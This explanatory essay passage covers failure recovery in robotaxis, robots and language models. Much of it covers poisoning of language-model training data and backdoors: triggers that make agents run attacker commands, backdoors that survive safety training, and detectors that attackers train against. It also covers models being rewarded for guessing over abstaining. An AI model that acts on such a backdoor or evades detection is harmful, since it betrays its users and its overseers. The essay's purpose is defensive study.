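Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model. The alternative is to put a separate program between the model and its tools, with fixed rules about which actions the model may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test such programs against attackers who know the rules, and says that nobody yet knows whether they will withstand attacks better than earlier defences. Evidence is also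 thin for agents that browse the web, where *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that adaptive testing has been limited in scope.

A developer can still use such rules without waiting for the tests, by assuming that some injections will succeed and removing permissions the product doesn't need. The pharmacy's assistant has to read what a customer types, but it doesn't need access to other customers' records. Without that access, it can't reveal them, whatever an attacker tells it to do.

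## How does each kind of system recover from a failure?

Removing permissions limits what an attacker can gain, but some attacks will still succeed, and parts also fail without an attacker. To recover, someone has to detect the failure, limit its effects, restore service, and change the system so the failure is less likely to recur.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe recovery with a model of four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A system that corrects an error before it causes incorrect service returns to OK. If it can't, engineers try to make it fail safely, as when a faulty train stops and the railway takes it out of service. Recovery is hardest after an unsafe failure, such as a train crash that leads the railway to revise its signals. Some losses can't be reversed, such as the leak of secret information.

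When a system can't continue normally, it can enter a safe state, a condition with acceptably low risk. A train can do this by stopping, but then it doesn't get passengers to their destinations. *The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, therefore defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". Cars, robots and language models differ in how much usefulness they lose by stopping and in whether stopping is safe.

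### Where an automated car should stop

When an automated car can't continue its trip, a person or the software has to carry out a fallback, which means taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stop. *SAE J3016*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines levels of driving automation partly by who handles the fallback. At Level 3, the software drives but a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the software has to manage the fallback itself. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto a clear shoulder unaided, but Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that this doesn't make them Level 4, because they can't do it in every situation that requires it.

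The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The right stop depends on the place and the fault. In an example from *Minimal risk condition*, by the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and turn on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop immediately.

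The definition of "minimal risk condition" guarantees less than the name suggests. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that if the condition is whatever stop a car can manage, a car that can only stop in its own lane always achieves it, so any car that reliably stops would qualify as Level 4. The article proposes separating the stop a car can attain from the stop people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may still have to stop in its lane, but people should expect it to reach the shoulder because the engine, brakes and steering still work. Stopping in the lane can therefore be the best remaining choice and still count as a failure of the driving system.

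In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that the rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", which a car must enter if the person who should take over doesn't respond. SAE observed that under the draft rules, manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts on the way to it, as a failure to reach this condition (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

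Deciding when a fallback should begin is also difficult. *ISO 23793-1*, the international standard for these manoeuvres, classifies them but does not cover how to detect a failure or how to decide to start a manoeuvre. ISO (2024) explains that the industry has no agreed classification of the many cases that can require a fallback.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, whom the impact threw into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

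| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
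| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet from where it first stopped |

The software detected a collision and braked, so the first two steps of recovery began well. It then chose its next action based on a wrong diagnosis. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that whether the car pulled over or stayed still depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but here it added to the injuries of the woman under the car.

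The car had evidence that could have corrected the diagnosis. Its body hid the pedestrian from the laser sensors, but her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The car stopped early only because a separate check detected that it wasn't moving properly. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after such a collision until it's clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff would be justified. The staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car had been moving for about three seconds. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly.

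The investigators found that the car's hardware and software had worked as specified, so this was again a case of a car misjudging its surroundings. Koopman advises reading their reports with caution because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain the public's trust. But the reports include evidence unfavourable to Cruise, such as the finding that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

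Cruise's organisation also recovered badly. The remote staff saw and heard what had happened almost immediately, but the company first classified the collision as minor. Its crisis team did not get a message making the dragging clear until more than six hours later. When Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging, but it did not volunteer this. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. The pedestrian survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

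To prevent a recurrence, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet driving a million miles a week would have such a collision every 10 to 100 weeks. The update was a sensible repair, but staying still isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone can inspect it.

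### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo driverless cars stopped. Fortune (2025) reports that some failed to cross intersections and others halted in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, so some cars waited and added to the congestion.

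A rise in demand can cause a long delay. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They can keep up with 9 a minute, but if 15 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 10 minutes. The service may fail even while the cars are working as designed, because they all depend on the same staff.

Waiting can keep a car from crossing in front of traffic it has misjudged, but it does less for people outside the car. A robotaxi stopped in an intersection may delay an ambulance or cause another driver to swerve. Waymo eventually limited these effects by telling its cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in groups. It resumed service a day after halting it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

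Waymo is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It is also revising its emergency procedures. The new information should reduce the number of requests for a human check, but Waymo will rely more on the software in situations where it once wanted a person to check. The company's account omits how many requests the cars made and how long they waited, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much more capacity Waymo needed to answer them.

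Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events that the designers planned for from resilience to those they did not. Waymo's plan covered a single dark traffic signal, and the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but thousands of dark signals at once exceeded the plan. Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff after a collision is still sound, because collisions are rare and moving the car can be very dangerous. Waiting works badly when an event affects the whole fleet, unless the company has enough staff or the cars can manage without them.

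### A robot arm can stop, but a walking robot may fall

Stopping is usually the right fallback for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The electrical safety standard *IEC 60204-1* describes three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An arm with good brakes can use any of these and hold its position afterwards.

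Even a robot arm can't stop safely at every moment. If it stops while pressing someone against a table, its brakes can keep the person trapped, so workers need a way to release the arm and push it away by hand. A gripper that opens when it loses power may drop what it is carrying. Returning the arm to service is simpler, because a worker can clear the area, find the cause of the failure and restart the arm from a known position.

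A walking robot uses its motors to keep its balance, so cutting their power can make it fall. As a rough model, treat the robot as a stiff pole balanced on one end, with its mass concentrated at height *h*. For small angles, a pole that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ will lean after *t* seconds by

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With *h* at 0.9 metres, a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 30 degrees in one second. A real robot may also fold at the knees and drop faster. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass falls 0.8 metres, it releases as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 5 metres.

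An emergency stop that protects a worker from a robot arm could therefore make a walking robot fall on them. Often, the robot should keep its balance while it steps away, kneels or sits down, and only then have its power cut. This takes time and doesn't work if the motors or sensors have failed. For those cases, engineers can keep people out of reach of a falling robot, or choose a design with wheels and a wide base. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, *ISO 25785-1*, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

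Detecting a failure is also less certain for a walking robot than for an arm. A walking robot constantly tips and catches itself, so its software has a fraction of a second to distinguish an ordinary stumble from the start of a fall. If the software reacts too readily, the robot will keep interrupting its work to sit down. After a real fall, the robot may be able to stand up again, but its operator should first check that it hasn't damaged a joint and that nobody is underneath, for the same reason that the Cruise car should have waited.

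### Is there a safe state for a language model?

A chatbot can stop producing text without the physical risks of a robot falling over or a vehicle blocking a road. But stopping only prevents further errors. If the chatbot has already told a customer to take ten tablets and that dose is wrong, the customer still has the wrong dose. Stopping can also deny help to someone who needs it. The main candidates for a chatbot's safe state are refusing a request, abstaining (admitting that the answer is unknown) and handing the conversation to a person.

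| Response | Where it works | Where it leaves the user worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Someone asks for help in poisoning a neighbour | A parent asks what to do after a child swallows tablets and gets no emergency advice |
| Abstaining | Someone asks for an obscure person's birthday | The model could have answered correctly, and the user turns to a less reliable website |
| Handing over | A customer takes several medicines that may interact | No pharmacist is available, and the customer waits or guesses |

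The safety of each response therefore depends on what the user does next. A refusal should at least direct the parent to a poison centre or emergency services. A handover needs enough people to respond, as Waymo found, and should include what the customer has already said.

A product can also continue with fewer functions. If the pharmacy's assistant starts giving unreliable answers, the operator can switch off the language model and let customers search the approved leaflets with ordinary software. Customers can no longer have a conversation, but they can still find the correct dose. This is often better than refusing every question, but it only works if the pharmacy built the leaflet search beforehand.

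### A false sentence raises no alarm

The operator can use these fallbacks only after detecting that something is wrong. A broken camera stops sending images, and a spinning wheel produces readings that don't match the car's other measurements. A hallucination is usually a fluent sentence that looks correct, because a false date can be as likely a continuation as a true one. Bloomfield and Rushby classify hallucinations as internal faults, though they can occur without any component breaking.

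When a language model writes a false sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it produces the next one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but a model that began by answering "no" might then support that answer with a false calculation, such as 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When the models were shown their false claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own as wrong and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. These are old models, and current ones usually work through a problem before answering, which makes this mistake easier to avoid, but a false claim early in a long conversation can still affect what follows.

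One way to detect a doubtful answer is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped a model's answers by meaning and calculated

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls on meaning *c*. If ten answers all have the same meaning, H is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method rated the wrong one as more doubtful about 79 per cent of the time on average.

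This is much better than chance but not good enough for a pharmacy to rely on alone. It can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently, for instance because many web pages contain it. It also takes several times as much computation, since the model has to produce several answers instead of one.

### Asking the model to correct itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could find its own mistakes when asked to review its answer, as developers had hoped. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

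Some of the earlier studies that reported improvements had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 per cent. The model could sometimes correct an answer once it learned that the answer was wrong, but it was bad at identifying wrong answers itself. There is no answer key when a customer asks about a medicine, so the lower scores, obtained without one, are the relevant ones.

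*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a language model's ability to correct a mistake depends on where the mistake appears. The same mistake was placed either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced these failures by 89.3 per cent.

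The size of that reduction suggests that the models had much of the ability they needed but often did not use it. Tsui suggests that their training examples rarely showed writers correcting their own mistakes. Models trained to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct results, had little or none of the problem. The 2023 result therefore doesn't show how current models perform, since many of them have had such training.

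Self-correction has a more lasting limit when the model lacks a fact. A model can recalculate 13 × 745 and find that it doesn't equal 9677, because the problem contains everything it needs. But if it has never learned a person's birthday, rereading its answer won't supply the date, and can at most prompt it to look the date up or abstain.

### Checking against something outside the model

The guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend suits tasks whose results are hard to produce but easier to check. For example, a program can run code and check whether the output is right. A legal argument is much harder to check, because a program has to find the relevant cases and determine whether they support the argument.

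*HalluHard* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, tests language models in four fields where answers take effort to check: legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each of its 950 questions starts a conversation of several turns, in which the model has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then retrieves the sources and checks whether they support what the model wrote. In the best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, about 30 per cent of the claims were still hallucinated. The questions were deliberately difficult, so everyday rates are probably lower. The test does show that a model can cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't make, so confirming that the source exists isn't enough.

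Running code catches a different group of errors. Programs often use packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from a public collection. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 19.7 per cent of the packages the models named did not exist. Trying to install an invented package usually fails, which alerts the developer to the error. But an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name, and installing it then runs the attacker's code instead of exposing the hallucination.

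These models are also from an earlier generation, so the percentage may not apply to current coding tools. Whichever model wrote the program, running it checks only the situations that somebody tried, so it may pass every test and still fail in others.

### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

If a product can't check an answer, often all it can do is abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers have been rewarding models for guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point it couldn't get by abstaining. If developers choose the highest-scoring models, they will tend to choose ones that guess.

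The paper also explains why the errors arise before this selection. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The prediction applies to models that always answer. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining, so hallucination isn't inevitable.

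Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required level of confidence, *t*, in each test and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain. Under ordinary scoring, it would expect to gain 0.6.

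OpenAI compared two of its models on *SimpleQA*, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The company Artificial Analysis uses a similar penalty in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 questions that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. It also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. This rate was 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and about 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. Both models answered about 55 per cent of all the questions correctly, so the newer one improved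 mostly by abstaining more often. It still answered a little over 20 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

The incentive argument is persuasive about how developers should compare models, but better scoring alone doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of its own confidence. How confident a model should be before it answers also depends on the use. Someone looking for ideas for a novel may welcome a guess that would be unacceptable in a pharmacy. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer models that answer more often, since users may leave a product that often responds with "I don't know".

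### Correcting an answer and undoing its effects

When a developer finds an error, the pharmacy can correct a leaflet, add a check or stop the assistant from answering one type of question. It can do this within hours and test the result. Changing what a model has learned is harder, especially if an attacker has poisoned its training data. None of these changes helps customers who have already received the wrong dose.

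To help those customers, the pharmacy has to know who they are and contact them before they act. This requires records of the conversations, which are private data that it must protect. Even a quick correction may come too late. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide used it for three months, and a later message from a chatbot could not have removed the bromide already in his body.

Recovery is a more immediate problem for agents because they act without waiting for a person to read their output. An agent can delete a draft email, but it can't retract one it has sent and can only follow up with an apology. A shop may refund a mistaken order, but money transferred to a criminal may be gone within minutes. Developers can prepare by keeping backups, holding large payments for an hour, and requiring a person's approval for anything the agent can't reverse.

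An automatic attempt to undo a mistake can also do damage. Suppose an agent appears to have paid an invoice twice and cancels one payment, but the two payments were for different invoices. One invoice then goes unpaid because the agent, like the Cruise car, misidentified the failure and carried out a recovery that would have been reasonable for a different one. For a large payment, it is safer to ask someone to check both invoices and freeze further transfers until they have.

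## Can a language model recover from poisoned training data?

If a model learned a wrong dose in training, a pharmacy that uses the model can't fix the error by correcting a leaflet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the training text slightly more probable. Each document slightly changes many weights, which also reflect many other documents, so a developer can't delete one document's influence the way they could delete a line in a database.

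In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that repeatedly pair some input with the output the attacker wants. One example usually has little effect, but the effects of many similar examples add up. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. A developer who collected poisoned data can at least inspect it, whereas someone who downloads a poisoned model may never see its training data.

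### Where the poison enters

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may get it into a model's training data. Attackers can also alter existing sources. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), one known method could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

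In fine-tuning, a later stage, developers train the model on a smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant. They usually select these examples more carefully, but outside contractors may write some of them, and one of those contractors could be an attacker.

An attacker can also target the documents or saved memories that a product uses when it answers. Many assistants search a collection of files, called a retrieval store, and add the most relevant passages to the model's input. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack in which five malicious documents per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Natanzi and Tang call this poisoning too, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is much easier to reverse.

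### Worse in general, or wrong on cue

Poisoned training data can make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this using perplexity, which is higher when a model finds ordinary text harder to predict. They compared poisoned models with otherwise identical clean ones and calculated

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1

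Δ is the relative increase in perplexity caused by poisoning, so a rise from 10 to 11 gives a Δ of 0.1. In the experiments, Δ grew roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the poisoned share therefore multiplies Δ by about 2ᵃ.

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, *a* should normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They attribute this to models learning much of what they know from rare examples, which gives exponents below 2 in their theory. Small amounts of poison would then do more damage than the smooth theory predicts.

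A developer can detect this general damage with ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, but *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a style of writing, and others that activate only when several separate words appear together, so people are unlikely to set them off by accident.

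### The study of 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so this implied that they were harder to poison. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data.

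Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

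One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Training on clean text also teaches the model little about a phrase that almost never appears in it.

The main limit of the pretraining result is that it tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that getting documents into the training data is harder for attackers than writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

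The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Both models are old, and an attacker would need to get access to a company's fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page.

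A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and using only clean data in the later stages. Each model had 32 attempts at each test prompt. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the smallest model ran the command at least once on 13 per cent of prompts, and the largest did so on 93 per cent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

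The attack became much weaker with less poison. When poison made up 0.0005 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts with the less effective trigger. The 250 documents that reliably made models produce gibberish contained slightly fewer tokens, 420,000. The comparison suggests that complex behaviour needs more poison, although the two experiments used different models and measures, and Hu and colleagues ran the 0.0005 per cent condition only once. They also gave every model the same amount of training text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

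### A wrong refund rule

Suppose an online furniture shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. Its support assistant answers questions using a retrieval store of help pages. An attacker steals a contractor's password and uploads a page titled "Updated returns policy", which says customers have 180 days. The page contains a false fact but no instructions to the model, unlike a typical prompt injection.

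Customers who ask about returns now get the wrong answer, because the search ranks the new page first and the model summarises it accurately. The attacker claims refunds on old orders. After two weeks, an accountant notices a rise in refunds for purchases more than 30 days old.

The shop first sends all refund questions to its staff to prevent more wrong answers. Its records show which pages the assistant used for each answer, and it used the planted page for all the wrong ones. An engineer deletes the page, blocks the stolen account and checks everything else the account uploaded. The engineer must also remove copies, for example from the search index or notes the assistant saved about earlier conversations, or the rule may come back.

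The engineer then asks about refunds in many ways and confirms that each answer gives the 30-day limit and comes from the genuine page. The assistant can then handle refund questions again. The repair takes a day, but the shop still has to decide what to do about customers who kept a sofa for two months because the assistant told them they could return it. To prevent another attack, the shop can require a second person to approve policy pages and record where each page came from.

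Suppose the shop also fine-tunes its model every month on past support conversations, and the latest training set included two weeks of conversations with the wrong rule. The engineer deletes the planted page as before, but the assistant still sometimes answers "180 days" because the rule is now in the model's weights. The model will probably follow the genuine page if the search finds it, but if a customer words the question unusually and the search misses the page, the model may repeat the wrong rule.

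Deleting the conversations from the training set doesn't help either, since the model has already learned from them. The shop has to change or replace the model, and the options require different knowledge:

| Method | What someone must know first | Cost | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document from the retrieval store | Which document is false, and where its copies are | Hours of work | Repeat the question and see which pages the assistant uses |
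| Return to an earlier model | When the poison entered | Little if the developer kept a clean version, but later improvements are lost | Test both versions for the bad behaviour |
| Further training | What the bad behaviour is, and preferably what triggers it | More training, with a risk of damaging other abilities | Test the trigger and variations of it |
| Unlearning | Which training examples were poisoned | Usually less than retraining, but may reduce accuracy | Compare with a model that never saw those examples |
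| Full retraining | Almost all the poisoned examples | The whole cost of training again | Test the new model and search the remaining data |

### Going back to an earlier model

The furniture shop can return to last month's model because it knows when the attacker uploaded the page. It loses a month of improvements but can recover most of them by repeating the fine-tuning without the bad conversations.

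Recovery is much harder if the poison entered during pretraining. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and in principle they could return to one saved before the first poisoned document appeared. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first will on average appear after only 0.4 per cent of the training, so going back that far is nearly the same as starting again. A company that bought the model from another developer can't do this itself, though it may be able to switch to a different model.

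### Training the poison away

The shop could instead train its model on many examples of the correct rule. This may correct a false claim that appears in the model's ordinary answers. It is less reliable for removing a backdoor, because the new examples may not include the trigger and so may not change how the model responds to it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models. The backdoors survived safety training, the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. According to Souly and colleagues, they were more likely to survive in larger models. Because these backdoors came from fine-tuning, the result doesn't show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

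Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted by poisoned data can survive later training. In their experiment, this training even made it more effective at first. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely ran the attacker's command because it hadn't learned to act as an agent. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught it to use a computer, and it then began to run the command when the trigger appeared. The final stages of training reduced this behavior only slightly or not at all.

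Further training sometimes helps. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, even though it had worked almost every time at first with each mix. A developer who doesn't know how the poisoned examples were mixed in therefore can't easily predict how much clean training would be enough.

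### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as poisoned ones, without repeating the whole training. The goal is a model close to the one that training would have produced without those examples. The most direct way to check the result is to train that model and compare the two, but this requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

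Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested unlearning methods against several kinds of poisoning. The methods showed some signs of being useful, but the researchers concluded that they were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. They also warned that narrow tests can create false confidence. *MUBox* (2025) found that results on image models varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the developer knew which examples were poisoned. An attacker may also interfere with the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that carefully chosen training data can make some unlearning methods much slower.

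Retraining avoids these problems only if the developer finds enough of the poison. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents like those in the gibberish experiment and the developer finds half of them. The other 250 are enough to create the backdoor, so the developer could pay for the whole training run again and get another poisoned model. Finding 400 would leave 100, which was too few in that experiment. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) makes the same objection to treating retraining as the best possible repair.

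Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method for cases where the developer has found only some of the poisoned examples. The method is designed to remove the model's response to the trigger, which also appears in the examples the developer hasn't found. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for an earlier technique. They tested the method on image models, whose triggers are often a fixed pattern of pixels, so it may not work as well on a language model whose trigger is a topic or a style.

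### Finding a backdoor without the data

Most of these repairs require someone to first discover that the model has a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test ways of detecting backdoors. They assumed that the investigator has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

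Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimising the input never found it, but they did find other inputs that made the model misbehave, much like ordinary jailbreaks. A simpler method tested about 24,000 tokens one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger whenever the backdoor worked well.

That result is less useful than it sounds, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. Testing the list takes about 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of tokens from it would take about 86 billion. Most of the models were also trained on data in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned, far more than in the pretraining attacks. No method found every backdoor, but the researchers found that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, which could warn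 an investigator that something was wrong.

In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed a scanner that has a model generate text freely, since it may repeat parts of the poisoned examples it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a hidden behaviour related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to that behaviour. The scanner may work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised.

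Another method reads the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It found the trigger in none of 16 when the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to evade it. Prompt injection defences also did well until attackers adapted to them.

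Detecting a trigger also doesn't guarantee that a developer can remove the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal signals detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch, while turning off certain other signals did suppress it.

It is similarly difficult to check that a repair has worked, because a related trigger may still work after the known one stops working. For one type of backdoor in *ToxScreen*, the poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden only by titles and similar phrases, but the trigger in use was his name, which never appeared in them. A developer should test variations of a trigger, but no number of tests can rule out one that nobody has thought of.

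### A poisoned stop sign

Attackers can also poison a vehicle's perception model. Fendley and colleagues trace the first such attack demonstrated on deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images. The model learned to misclassify stop signs with these stickers while still recognising ordinary ones.

Repairing that model involves the same problems as repairing a language model, but the vehicle may have other ways to avoid a crash. Its map may show a stop sign at the junction. If another car is crossing, a laser sensor can detect it even if the model misclassifies the sign, and a separate program can brake because the cars' paths intersect. This works only if the second source of information is independent, so a second camera that uses the same poisoned model would add little.

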